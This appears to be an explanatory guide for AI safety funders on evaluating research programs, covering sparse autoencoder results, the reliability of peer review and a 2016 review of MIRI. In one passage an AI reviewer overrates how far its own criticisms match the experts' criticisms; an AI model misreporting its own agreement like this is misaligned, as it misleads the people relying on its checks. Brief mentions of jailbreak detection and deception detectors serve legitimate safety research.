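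The first thorough comparisons of sparse autoencoders with simpler methods were discouraging. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simple methods matched autoencoders at several tasks where autoencoders had looked promising, such as spotting poor-quality data. It also noted that earlier studies reporting success had each examined a single example, with comparisons of varying rigour. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes how the researchers, who had wanted autoencoders to do better, were repeatedly fooled by good early results that disappeared once they looked hard for a strong alternative.

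Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported its own negative results in March 2025. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reasoned that if autoencoders would one day help with ambitious goals such as detecting deception, they should already make something new possible. They tested this by trying to recognise when a user wants help with something harmful, even if the request contains a jailbreak (a trick for getting past a model's safety training). They trained classifiers on some jailbreaks and tested them on others.

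The competing method was a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns from labelled examples and uses all of the model's internal activity. It was almost perfect, even on unfamiliar jailbreaks. A classifier using a single autoencoder feature could not fit even the training examples. One using about twenty features did well on familiar kinds of prompts but clearly worse on new ones, where the team had expected autoencoders to have an advantage. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap. A probe given only the autoencoder's reconstruction also did worse, which suggests that the autoencoder had discarded relevant information.

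This experiment was only one of the reasons Smith and colleagues changed direction. Other groups had reported failures on other tasks, and the few clear successes seemed contrived. The team gave basic autoencoder research a lower priority and speculated that the field had over-invested in it. It kept autoencoders as a tool because they had helped it notice accidental patterns in its own data. It planned to study models deliberately made deceptive, models that reason at length before answering, and what changes inside a model during further training. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists some of what team members published later that year, including work on comparing models before and after chat training and on the difficulty of evaluating deception detectors.

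The DeepMind team had put a lot of work into autoencoders, so its change of direction was strong evidence. But two of the five researchers who wrote the Kantamneni paper also co-wrote the DeepMind report, so a funder should not count the report and the paper as independent evidence.

Defenders replied that the test was badly chosen. Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, argued that even a perfect autoencoder might not have beaten the probe. Marks thought the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts, and that a negative answer counts against interpretability in general as much as against autoencoders. Marks preferred tests on problems where nobody has the labelled data that a probe needs. In one earlier experiment, researchers had used autoencoder features to stop a classifier relying on gender without any data that isolated gender, though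 Marks acknowledged that simply deleting gendered words had since worked well on the same task.

A member of the DeepMind team replied that people care about detecting harmful intent, and that a narrow loss would have been acceptable, but such a clear one suggested that the autoencoders had failed to find the right concepts. The two sides turned out to be closer than they had first seemed. Marks had expected only a rough tool for grouping a model's activity, but agreed that anyone who had hoped for a complete and accurate account of a model had good reason to be disappointed.

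The number of papers reflected little of this. For 2025, Arb Research lists 44 outputs on this line of work and estimates that 50 to 100 people worked on it full time. The list includes the negative paper by Kantamneni and colleagues and others that criticise the method, so the total does not measure support for it.

Later tests returned to the question of whether the features were real. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built artificial data whose true features they knew. In the paper's conference version, three of the four leading designs recovered only 7% to 9% of those features, although they accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, point out that autoencoders and several other tools can produce plausible explanations even of networks with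 random weights. Readable features had attracted many people to the method, but they are weak evidence for it if they also appear in networks that have learned nothing.

In October 2026, Cammarata questioned the original reason for using autoencoders too, arguing in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the evidence for superposition. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped find the best-known example, a circuit in an image model that seemed to store information about cars in neurons for dogs. Its discoverers had never seen another such circuit, and Cammarata knew of no published second one. Apparently nobody had replicated the example, although many researchers had built on the idea for six years.

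Cammarata estimates that in one open language model, roughly 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity) have one main job. The figure depends on how much weak activity the evaluator includes and on what counts as one job, and Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper from Goodfire (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports that switching off the weakest 92.2% of certain neurons' activity in another model raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. This is further evidence, but it isn't independent because Cammarata is a coauthor.

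Support from outside Goodfire came in November. Shone and Dunlap (2026), working in a fellowship at Anthropic, looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* reports that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 2026), posted the same month, gives theoretical reasons to expect such a result, including that packing concepts into neurons would create too much interference.

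inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated Goodfire's sparsity test on 23 models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them. In one family, the number needed for each word or word fragment rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest. Even if every neuron has a clear meaning, nobody can read that many by hand. The same group plans to test the 90% figure next.

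A funder in December 2026 therefore has fairly good evidence that neurons are easier to read than most researchers had assumed, but much less evidence that reading them will make AI safer. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Autoencoders also did worse in a similar comparison in 2025. Neurons need no extra training, however, and they steered models' behaviour about as well as trained methods did. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, praised Goodfire's work but returned to the field's original aims, which included anticipating harmful behaviour that nobody has yet seen. Two months is too soon to expect other researchers to have committed substantial resources to using the work, so the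 fact that they haven't isn't evidence against the new claims.

### Researchers gather where progress shows

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who works mostly on theory, would see a more general problem in this history. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), he compared his colleagues to the drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because that is where he can see. Researchers who work on the hardest parts of alignment may have nothing to show for years, so they struggle to get grants, get discouraged or move to something easier. Those who choose tractable problems publish results, which attract money and recruits. Each researcher can sincerely believe that their problem matters, but the field still drifts towards work that is easy to make progress on.

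If Wentworth is right, uptake may still be good evidence that a result is correct, but it is weak evidence that the problem was worth solving, because newcomers take up work that they can extend in six months. Uptake of the lie detector would support the claim that the method can solve its problem much more than the claim that solving it would help with future systems.

The most persuasive answer is that researchers also need measurable tests to see their own mistakes. The DeepMind team had a task with a measurable result and a simple method to beat, so it could discover that autoencoders were disappointing. A program without such tests might have continued for another decade. Marks similarly argued that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, even a vague and approximate version should be useful already. On this view, when a researcher can't show progress on a hard problem, it may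 be because there hasn't been any.

This answer weakens Wentworth's argument but doesn't refute it. The DeepMind team chose its task partly because it could measure the result objectively, and Marks complained that researchers had chosen the wrong tasks. Measurable tests can therefore correct a field's beliefs about its methods without changing its choice of problems. The disagreement is about whether work on tractable problems eventually leads to the hard ones, and nobody can settle that by counting papers. A funder can ask each program which hard problem its current work is supposed to lead to, and what the next step would be.

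### Look the program up

The *Shallow review* is a good starting point for seeing where a program fits in the field. Arb Research went through a year of papers and posts and organised about 800 links into short entries. A typical entry gives a program's reason for expecting to help, some of the people involved, its funders, its published critics, related programs, and an estimate of how many people work on it. A funder can question one of the critics, look for a rival among the related programs, and check the list of funders to see whether apparently separate supporters share a source of money.

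The reviewers say they are not specialists in most of the subjects and spent about two hours on each entry. They also say they try to include early and obscure work but mostly fail, and end up with problems people can already write papers on. Coefficient Giving paid for the review and also funds many of the programs in it.

The entry for the Learning-Theoretic Agenda shows how output totals can mislead. The program is trying to develop a mathematical theory of intelligent agents that could define what it means for an AI's goals to match a person's. It has six listed outputs, compared with 44 for sparse autoencoders, which makes it look negligible. But only about three people work on it, so it has about two outputs per person, while the autoencoder work has fewer than one. The difference in totals therefore comes entirely from the number of people. Neither ratio measures quality, since one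 of the six outputs is just an index of blog posts.

### When almost nobody uses the work

Low uptake can mean that the work is bad, but it can also mean that the work is too new for anyone to have used it or that it belongs to no existing discipline. Research on idealised agents often falls outside existing disciplines, and one post in the review is called *Agent foundations: not really math, not really science*. A mathematician may find the theorems too simple to be interesting, while a machine learning engineer has no system to try them on, so neither has much reason to use them.

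The funder can start by listing five people who ought to find the work useful if it is good, and asking them these questions.

| Question | Bad work | New work | Work with no discipline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have you tried it? | Yes, and I stopped | Not yet | No, it isn't my field |
| How has interest changed? | It rose, then fell | It is low but growing | It has been low for years |
| Who uses it now? | Mostly the team's friends | A few people testing it | A few people who came from different fields |
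| Does the team use its own earlier results? | Seldom | It is too early to tell | Yes, regularly |

The first question is the most useful, because the silence of people who never opened the paper is almost no evidence about its quality. If four of the five tried the method and gave it up, the funder should ask each of them why. It is much worse for the program if the method didn't work on their models than if using it would have required learning a year of new mathematics.

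Work outside any established discipline is hardest to distinguish from work sustained by a small group of loyal followers, since both can have a few devoted users and attract little interest for years. The funder can find out whether any of those users began as sceptics, and whether any started using the work without knowing the founder. The funder also needs to compare the work's uptake with that of similar work at the same age. A new training technique may spread within months because anyone can download the code, while a new mathematical theory may take years to find its second user.

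If nobody has tried the work, the funder can give an independent group a small grant to repeat the program's main result. The grant gives the group a reason to finish even if it finds the work dull. It should pay the same amount whether the replication succeeds or fails, and the group should agree to publish either way.

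## Commission expert reviews and allow for their errors

If a funder is still undecided about a large grant after studying a program's arguments, forecasts, endorsements and uptake, it can pay specialists to read the program's work closely. Unlike with endorsements, the funder chooses both the reviewers and the question, and hears unfavourable answers too. But reviewers of the same research disagree a great deal, so the overall verdict from three reviews may depend mostly on which three people the funder chose.

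### Ask separate questions

If a funder asks reviewers "Is this a good program?", each may interpret the question differently. It is better to ask about correctness, difficulty, novelty and relevance to risk separately, partly because different people can judge each one.

| Question | What to ask about the lie detector | Who can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Does it catch as many lies as the team reports, on examples it wasn't trained on? | A machine learning engineer with time to rerun the code |
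| Difficulty | How long would another capable group have needed to build it? | Researchers who have built similar tools |
| Novelty | Which earlier work comes closest, and what does this add? | Someone who follows research on how models work internally |
| Relevance to risk | If every result is right, will it help with the systems that developers build next? | People who have studied advanced AI and disagree about it |

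A difficult result is evidence that the team is capable, even if the result turns out not to matter.

Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, recommended something similar for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference they chaired in 2014. They wanted reviewers to score clarity, rigour, significance and originality separately, so that the organisers could decide how much each should count. In 2014, two groups of reviewers scored some of the same papers. The correlation between the groups' scores was 0.55 for overall quality but only 0.27 for likely impact. Reviewers had just two options for impact, which may have lowered the second figure, but people may well agree less about whether work matters than about whether it is sound.

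Reviewers can also agree about a proposal's weaknesses and still give it different scores. Hamilton (2018), in *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, quotes a researcher who was surprised that each reviewer scored consistently, but different reviewers gave very different scores for the same number of weaknesses. A funder can reduce this problem by asking reviewers for a probability, or for a comparison with two papers they all know, instead of a score out of ten.

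### How much do reviewers agree?

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of medical research, relies on expert reviewers to choose among grant applications. For *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (2018), Pier, Brauer and colleagues recreated this process with 43 reviewers and 25 real applications. They found that reviewers did not agree about the applications' quality in either their scores or their written critiques. An application's outcome seemed to depend more on who reviewed it than on what it proposed.

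However, the NIH had eventually funded all of these applications, some only after revision, according to Biocompare's *Study Recommends Modified Lottery for NIH Grant Funding*. The reviewers were therefore trying to tell excellent applications from good ones, and might have agreed about a terrible one.

Agreement is also low when the applications are more varied. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) uses 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders to estimate the reliability of a single review, meaning the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between applications. That share was between 0.18 and 0.29. Differences in reviewers' strictness explained very little of the disagreement, so adjusting for strictness would hardly help. Most of the disagreement depended on the particular application or on how a particular reviewer read it.

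In Hesselberg and colleagues' study, specialists disagreed about 15% more than general panel members, although the researchers had expected them to agree more. Specialists may notice problems that informed people judge differently, or funders may send them the most complicated applications. Reviewers who had to examine an application in depth disagreed about 6% less, which is a reason to pay for more of each reviewer's time.

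Reviewers can agree closely without helping a funder choose between programs. If three reviewers give every program seven out of ten, they agree perfectly, but the funder can't tell which program is better. Pina, Hren and Marušić (2015), in *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, found that reviewers of a European research scheme generally agreed closely, and suggested that this was partly because most proposals were good. One of the Norwegian funders had the lowest disagreement of the four but also the lowest reliability, because its scores were bunched together.

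The evidence closest to AI safety comes from NeurIPS, which has twice sent about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) compares the two experiments.

| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that two committees judged | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which they disagreed | 26% | 23% |
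| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | About 50% | 51% |

In 2021, Beygelzimer and colleagues asked the people in charge of the disputed papers what had happened. In about half the answers, they called the paper borderline. In others, they said that experts disagreed about the value of the work, or that one committee had found a serious problem, such as an incorrect proof, that the other had missed.

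Choosing the best papers was even harder. One committee recommended 29 of the 882 papers for special attention at the conference and the other recommended 25, but only three papers were on both lists. A funder who wants the best two programs out of fifty has a similar problem.

Even perfect agreement would not show that the committees were right. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees could agree on every paper by counting its references.

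### How many reviewers?

If one review has reliability r, the average of n independent reviews has reliability

n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

If a single review has a reliability of 0.25, the average of three reviews has a reliability of 0.5 and the average of nine has a reliability of 0.75, a common threshold for "good". Hesselberg and colleagues calculated that the four Norwegian funders would need between 8 and 14 reviewers per application to reach 0.75.

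Commissioning reviews can be expensive. The Unjournal commissions public evaluations of economics and policy research, and its *Benchmarking AI Research Evaluation* puts the cost at about $1,700 per paper, which covers two evaluators and the cost of managing them. At that rate, nine reviewers would cost about $7,700, which is little for a $2 million grant but far too much for a $20,000 one. A funder making small grants may do better to pay one engineer to rerun the code than to commission nine reviews.

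Averaging reduces only the errors that differ from one reviewer to another. Each score can be written as

score = true quality + shared bias + personal error

If the reviewers' personal errors are independent and typically about 2 points, averaging the scores of n reviewers reduces this error to about 2/√n, which is 1 point with four reviewers and half a point with 16. Adding reviewers does not reduce the bias they share.

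Suppose the proof program deserves 7 out of 10 and the lie detector deserves 6.5, but every reviewer takes a point off the proof program because its approach is unfamiliar. The table gives the chance that the proof program still gets the higher average score.

| Reviewers for each program | If reviewers share no bias | If all of them take off a point |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57% | 43% |
| 4 | 64% | 36% |
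| 16 | 76% | 24% |

With a shared bias, hiring more reviewers makes the funder more likely to choose the wrong program, and more confident about it.

### Novel ideas and close experts

Reviewers may be biased against unfamiliar ideas. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, randomly assigned 150 short medical research proposals to 142 researchers, who scored 15 each without knowing who had written them. They measured novelty by how many pairs of a proposal's keywords had never appeared together in the medical literature. A little novelty raised the scores, but the most novel fifth of proposals scored lower. They controlled for the applicants' publication records and the subject of the proposal, but couldn't rule out that highly novel proposals were worse on average.

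Boudreau and colleagues also found that reviewers gave lower scores to proposals close to their own work. The closest reviewers scored proposals about one point out of ten lower than the most distant reviewers did. Reviewers were assigned at random, so differences in the proposals' quality can't explain this. The researchers found no sign that reviewers were protecting their own interests, and thought it more likely that experts see more of a proposal's faults.

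This could easily distort a comparison between two AI safety programs. If specialists in lie detection review the detector while general machine learning researchers review the proof program, the detector may lose a point because its reviewers know more. The funder should choose reviewers whose expertise is about equally close to the program they judge, or have the same people review both. It shouldn't avoid specialists, since Boudreau and colleagues thought specialists' rankings were more meaningful than the average of a larger, less expert group.

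To limit the bias against novelty, the funder can compare unusual programs with each other and ask reviewers to distinguish "I can see why this would fail" from "I have never seen anyone do this".

### Do good scores predict good research?

Li and Agha (2015), in *Big names or big ideas*, followed 137,215 grants that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. They compared grants in the same field and year whose applicants had similar publication records, experience and institutions. A review score about ten percentile points worse predicted 15% fewer citations, 7% fewer publications and 22% fewer papers among the most cited 0.1%. The reviewers therefore gave the NIH information that it couldn't have learned from an applicant's CV.

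Fang and colleagues (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, replied that this doesn't help much with the choices the NIH now faces. It rarely funds applications outside the top 20%, so they reanalysed only the 102,740 grants with scores in that range. The scores accounted for about 1% of the variation in output. If the NIH had funded only half of these grants, chosen by score, a grant from the more cited half would have had a 58% chance of being chosen, compared with 50% under random selection. Fang and colleagues suggested choosing among the strongest applications at random or according to the funder's priorities.

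The two findings are compatible because a weak relationship can be clear across 100,000 grants and still be almost useless for choosing between two. A funder therefore shouldn't decide on a large grant based on one good score alone.

The evidence is mixed on whether reviewers are better at spotting weak work or strong work. Cortes and Lawrence checked how often the 2014 NeurIPS submissions had been cited after seven years. Among accepted papers, the correlation between reviewers' quality scores and citations was only 0.05, which could easily be chance. Among the rejected papers they could trace, it was 0.22. Li and Agha instead found that scores were most informative among the best grant applications, but they studied only applications that the NIH had funded. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise*, another study of grant applications, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application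 deserved funding for 81–82% of the weaker applications, but for only 33–35% of the top-scoring ones. On balance, a funder can put more trust in reviewers who independently find the same serious flaw than in a small difference between two high scores.

These studies all measured output by citations or publications, and none measured whether the research made anyone safer, which is what an AI safety funder wants to know.

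### Should reviewers know the authors, or each other's views?

A famous author's name can make reviewers less likely to reject a paper. In *Nobel and novice* (2022), Huber and colleagues invited more than 3,300 researchers to review a finance paper by a Nobel laureate and a little-known junior colleague. Of the reviewers who saw only the laureate's name, 23% recommended rejection, compared with 48% of those who saw no name and 65% of those who saw only the junior author's name.

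A funder can remove names from a paper before asking reviewers whether its results are correct or new. Specialists in AI safety will often guess who wrote it anyway, so the funder should ask reviewers whether they recognized the work. A team's ability to carry out a plan does depend on who is in it, so the funder can reveal the names and ask about that after reviewers have submitted their opinions of the work.

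Reviewers usually agree more after they confer, but they aren't necessarily more accurate. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) describes an experiment with four mock NIH panels, in which agreement was measured so that 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement among individual reviewers was 0.08 before discussion. Afterwards, agreement within panels rose to 0.67, but agreement between panels was −0.05. Each panel had settled on its own view, and another panel would probably have reached a different one.

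Discussion is still useful for passing on facts. If one reviewer finds that the lie detector's test examples were also in its training data, the others should know. The funder can collect written reviews first, circulate the factual points without the scores, and then let reviewers revise their answers if they explain why.

The funder should keep the original scores as well as the revised ones, because a single agreed score doesn't show how far apart the reviewers were. Scores of 7, 7 and 7 have the same average as 10, 8 and 3, but the second program needs further discussion. *Do funding applications where peer reviewers disagree have higher citations?* measured disagreement by the standard deviation and range of a panel's scores, which a funder can calculate in a minute.

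The funder should also write down what each disagreement is about. If two reviewers disagree about whether the code works, someone can run it. If they disagree about whether the detector will work on a larger model, the funder can ask each for a dated prediction. If they disagree only about how much a partial success would be worth, a third reviewer may not help, and the funder has to decide.

### Ideas before and after someone tries them

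Reviewers often have to judge work that nobody has done yet. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, tested how well such judgments match reviews of the finished work. They took research ideas that experts had already scored, some written by human researchers and some by an AI system using Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They randomly assigned 43 of these ideas to 43 researchers, who spent an average of 103 hours carrying them out and wrote short papers about the results. Other experts then reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas had come from.

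| Average score out of 10 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness, human ideas | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Effectiveness, AI ideas | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall, human ideas | 4.6 | 4.0 |
| Overall, AI ideas | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Before anyone tried the ideas, the AI's ideas scored clearly higher than the human ones. Afterwards they scored slightly lower, though with only 43 ideas that difference could be chance. On most measures, an idea's score beforehand correlated only weakly with its score afterwards. Among the AI ideas, those rated more exciting beforehand tended to produce papers rated less exciting.

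The researchers made only small changes to the ideas, and these changes explained little of the drop. A larger reason was that the first reviewers had often assumed the method would work. One wrote that an idea would make a solid paper if the experiments succeeded, while admitting that they might not. The first reviewers also almost entirely overlooked missing comparisons with simpler methods, high computing costs and poor performance outside the original setting. The later reviewers noticed these problems once they had results.

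Si and colleagues studied only projects on new ways of prompting language models, each lasting three months or less. A ten-year program in agent foundations is very different, but its reviewers have even less to look at, so there is no reason to expect their judgments to be more accurate.

The funder should ask reviewers two questions instead of the usual one: how likely the method is to work, and how valuable it would be if it did. Suppose a reviewer would give the lie detector 9 out of 10 if it works and 2 if it doesn't, and thinks it has a 30% chance of working. Her expected score is 4.1, but she may write down 8 or 9 if the proposal is exciting and nobody asks her how likely it is to work. The funder should also ask reviewers for the simplest method that might do the same job, and what the work would cost at full scale.

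A polished proposal also deserves some suspicion. Six of the AI ideas called for people to evaluate the results by hand, which made at least one of them more exciting to reviewers. The researchers who carried out these ideas used automatic evaluations instead to save time and money. A funder can check whether the budget covers the most impressive part of the plan.

### What experts think the field should work on

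Funders sometimes want to compare whole areas of research before they commission reviews of particular programs. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked specialists to rate 105 areas of AI reliability and security research from 1 to 5 for importance and tractability. An area was important if solving its main problems would greatly reduce the risk of severe harm, and tractable if another $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied each area's two average scores to rank the areas by "promise".

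Research on how new abilities emerge as AI models grow scored highest, with 21.25 out of 25. Evaluations of whether AI could help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons came second, with 20.22. But only 53 of 515 people invited took part, and most rated just a few areas. The top score is based on three ratings of importance and four of tractability. If one person had rated the tractability of that research a point lower, it would have come third.

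The most useful distinction in the results is between importance and tractability. Respondents considered eight areas very important but doubted that $10 million over two years would achieve much in them. One was eliciting latent knowledge, or getting a model to reveal what it knows, which is close to what the lie detector team wants to do. Two funders who accept the same ratings could still decide differently about the detector if one can spend $10 million and the other can spend $100 million over a decade.

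The survey is less useful for showing where rival camps disagree, because respondents chose the categories that matched their own expertise. A researcher who thinks mathematical proofs will never apply to neural networks probably didn't rate work on such proofs, so an area's ratings may come mainly from people who already believe in it. A funder who wants to know where experts disagree most should ask the same people about every program on its shortlist, including the ones they would never join.

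### AI models as reviewers

An AI model can review a paper for a few dollars, so a funder could have one read everything a program has written. The Unjournal compared GPT-5.2 Pro's ratings of 55 papers with those of the human experts it had paid. The correlation was about 0.4 to 0.6, depending on what was being rated. Since human experts also disagree with each other, even a perfect reviewer would not have matched their ratings exactly.

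These are early results from a pilot, and some individual cases are more informative than the average. Human experts rated one paper on regrowing forests at the 50th percentile, while GPT-5 Pro rated it at the 87th. The experts worried that the paper's forecasting method used information from the period it was supposed to predict, and none of the model's criticisms clearly made this point. When reviewing a study of child development, the model focused on statistical methods, while the human experts asked whether a questionnaire gave valid results in India.

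The Unjournal also had GPT-5 Pro rate how well the two sets of criticisms matched, and it overestimated the match. In one case, the human evaluators had found a mistake in converting units, while the model had criticized the wording of the same question. GPT-5 Pro rated this as 90% agreement. A funder who uses one model to check another should therefore read a sample of the comparisons.

*Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites a similar finding from a 2025 comparison by Shin and colleagues, in which AI-written reviews focused too much on technical validity and covered novelty less than expert reviews did. The models in these comparisons are at least about a year old, and current ones are probably better at finding errors.

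Models are most useful where the funder can confirm their findings without having to trust their judgment. A model can translate a proof into a formal language so that a computer can check every step, though a mathematician must still confirm that the translated theorem and its definitions match the paper's. It can also rerun the lie detector's code to check whether the results match, search the training data for the test examples, or recalculate a paper's statistics from the raw data.

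No similar check exists for relevance. A model's prediction that the lie detector will matter in ten years may be right, but the funder can't test it today. Developers also can't easily train a model to make such judgments, because they have few correct answers to train it on. They could use experts' opinions or citation counts instead, but the model might then learn the experts' biases or learn to favour fashionable work.

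Asking the same model ten times would not solve this, since its ten answers would share whatever bias it has. Models from different companies may also share biases, because they learn from much of the same text.

A funder can save money by having a model check the proofs, code and statistics first and giving its results to the human reviewers. An engineer can then confirm the two or three most serious errors, and the specialists can spend their paid hours judging whether the work will matter.

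## A worked case: one funder's reviews of MIRI

Between 2016 and 2020, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) made four general grants to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), totaling about $14.6 million. The funder published its doubts about MIRI's research when it made the first grant, and MIRI's leaders later published doubts of their own. An evaluator can therefore check each indicator available at the time against what happened afterwards.

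### What MIRI was trying to do

Yudkowsky and two others founded MIRI in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, according to its chief executive's *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024). They assumed a more intelligent system would also be more moral. Yudkowsky decided this was completely wrong, and MIRI turned to the alignment problem around 2003. It made agent foundations its main focus in 2013.

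Much of that work concerned two gaps in the theory of reasoning. The first is logical uncertainty. Someone who can't calculate the trillionth digit of π can sensibly give each possible digit a 10% chance. Standard probability theory doesn't allow this, because it assumes a reasoner already knows everything that follows from its beliefs. The second is reflection. A program that rewrites itself should first check that the new version reasons reliably, but Gödel's theorems show that a powerful logical system can't prove its own consistency.

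MIRI didn't plan to build an AI out of theorem provers. Its director wrote in September 2016 that practical advanced AI would almost certainly not be based on logic (Soares 2016, *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*). He expected any such system to face the same gaps, and he thought logic was the simplest setting in which to study them. Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, later summarised the case as he understood it: people may be unable to correct an advanced AI once it is powerful enough, even small design mistakes could be catastrophic, and designers who lack a satisfying account of how an AI should reason will make many such mistakes.

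Soares thought two disagreements explained most of the difference between MIRI's priorities and those of the funder's advisors. He was more pessimistic than the advisors about making very capable AI safe without a principled understanding of its reasoning. He was also more optimistic that basic research could change which kind of advanced AI came first.

Open Philanthropy found MIRI especially hard to assess. MIRI worked outside mainstream academia, often on problems that didn't fit into any academic subfield, so few people clearly had the background to judge its work.

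### The 2016 review

MIRI sent the funder five papers or results from the previous 18 months that it considered particularly noteworthy. The funder had asked MIRI to favour work by newer staff, because a grant would pay for more people like them. This also avoided older work that MIRI might have done with Paul Christiano, one of the funder's technical advisors.

Each of the four written papers was reviewed by two of the four advisors (Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei). The funder also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. The fifth result was still confidential, so MIRI presented it in person to Dewey and Christiano. Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda and how it might make AI safer. Finally, the funder's staff and advisors met for a day to discuss their findings.

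They concluded that MIRI had made relatively limited progress and that its agenda had little potential to reduce risk compared with other research they might fund. They called the second conclusion particularly tentative. The advisors agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years.

Reviewers generally found the papers technically nontrivial but unimpressive. According to the funder, its advisors thought that an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce a comparable body of work in one to three years, and that a supervised student would produce substantially more.

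One paper, which described software that lets a theorem-proving system reason about its own proofs, did much better. In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), the external reviewer estimated that only about 20 people in the world could start such a project immediately. But the two advisors who reviewed the paper doubted that practical AI systems would ever face the problem it addressed. One still thought the work about as promising as other safety research proposals, and the other thought it less promising than usual. Asking about difficulty and relevance separately kept praise for the difficult work from hiding the doubts about its relevance.

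The funder considered giving $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more full-time researchers. It gave $500,000 instead, for several reasons:

- It was unsure of its own verdict. Christiano had thought about these questions longest, and he tended to be the most optimistic advisor.
- MIRI's approach was unusual, and other funders were unlikely to support it.
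- MIRI had been among the first to describe the alignment problem in detail, and had helped other researchers and organisations get started.
- MIRI's staff had spent a lot of time on the review.

The funder also chose the grant amount to signal that it saw substantial value in MIRI but did not fully endorse it. It expected to renew the grant after a year. After two years, it would probably want a stronger and more easily evaluated case for the research, impressive results from a newer machine learning agenda, or some other new benefit.

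### What Soares predicted

Before the reviews began, the funder asked Soares to predict them. The table compares his forecasts for the external reviewers with what they wrote. The reviewers didn't use his three labels, so the match is approximate.

| Paper | Bad | Meh | Good | What the reviewers thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities that respect logical relations between claims | 20% | 60% | 20% | One was unexcited by the problem but liked the general area; the other was "not extremely impressed" |
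| Probabilities that respect observed patterns | 35% | 57% | 8% | One found gaps in the proofs; the other said it added very little |
| A theory of approximate answers (unfinished draft) | 40% | 35% | 25% | Internal and external opinions together were very mixed |
| Software that reasons about its own proofs | 25% | 65% | 10% | The only reviewer praised it |

Soares was broadly right, and he predicted in detail the complaint that the second paper ignored standard simplifications. But he had two misses. He gave only a 10% chance of "good" to the paper that received the most praise, though a single 10% event is weak evidence of poor forecasting. He also said he would be quite surprised if anyone called the second paper's result incorrect. A reviewer found problems in its main proof and said the result's validity could not be established, though the proof could probably be repaired. Soares agreed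 that the proof was "a bit lax", and a colleague posted clarifications.

His forecasts show that he understood how outsiders would see MIRI's papers, but they are weak evidence of whether the papers mattered. MIRI expected a lukewarm reception whether or not it had made substantial progress, because reviewers would not have time for the long discussions needed to appreciate the work. If a lukewarm reception was 60% likely in either case, its likelihood ratio was 1. A sceptical funder might have thought it 80% likely if the work was poor and 60% likely if it was good. Even then, lukewarm reviews would have lowered the funder's confidence in the work only slightly, for example from 10% to about 8%.

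The forecasts would have been more useful if Soares had predicted an outcome that would distinguish good work from bad. He came close once, when he wrote that he would be very surprised if an advisor understood both a result and MIRI's reasons for wanting it, and still thought the result had no bearing on the problem. Such a judgment would have been evidence against MIRI, but the two sides needed a way to agree on whether the advisor had understood.

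### Should good work look impressive?

Yudkowsky had a deeper objection to judging MIRI by the difficulty of its mathematics. In an email that the funder saw before the reviews, he predicted that techniques people could eventually use in a safe AI would have very simple cores. Such an idea might take three paragraphs to explain, and a reviewer who had not spent years on the problem would think, "Oh I could have thought of that." He added that if a MIRI result looked hard, MIRI was probably still confused about that part of the problem. By this standard, the most admired of the four papers was not necessarily the most valuable.

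His example was Judea Pearl's work on causation, which rests on a simple idea despite the clever theorems that followed. This is a good reason not to reject an idea for being simple. But unimportant ideas are often simple too, so if reviewers ignore difficulty, they need other evidence of importance. They could ask whether the idea lets people solve a problem they couldn't solve before, or whether other researchers start using it.

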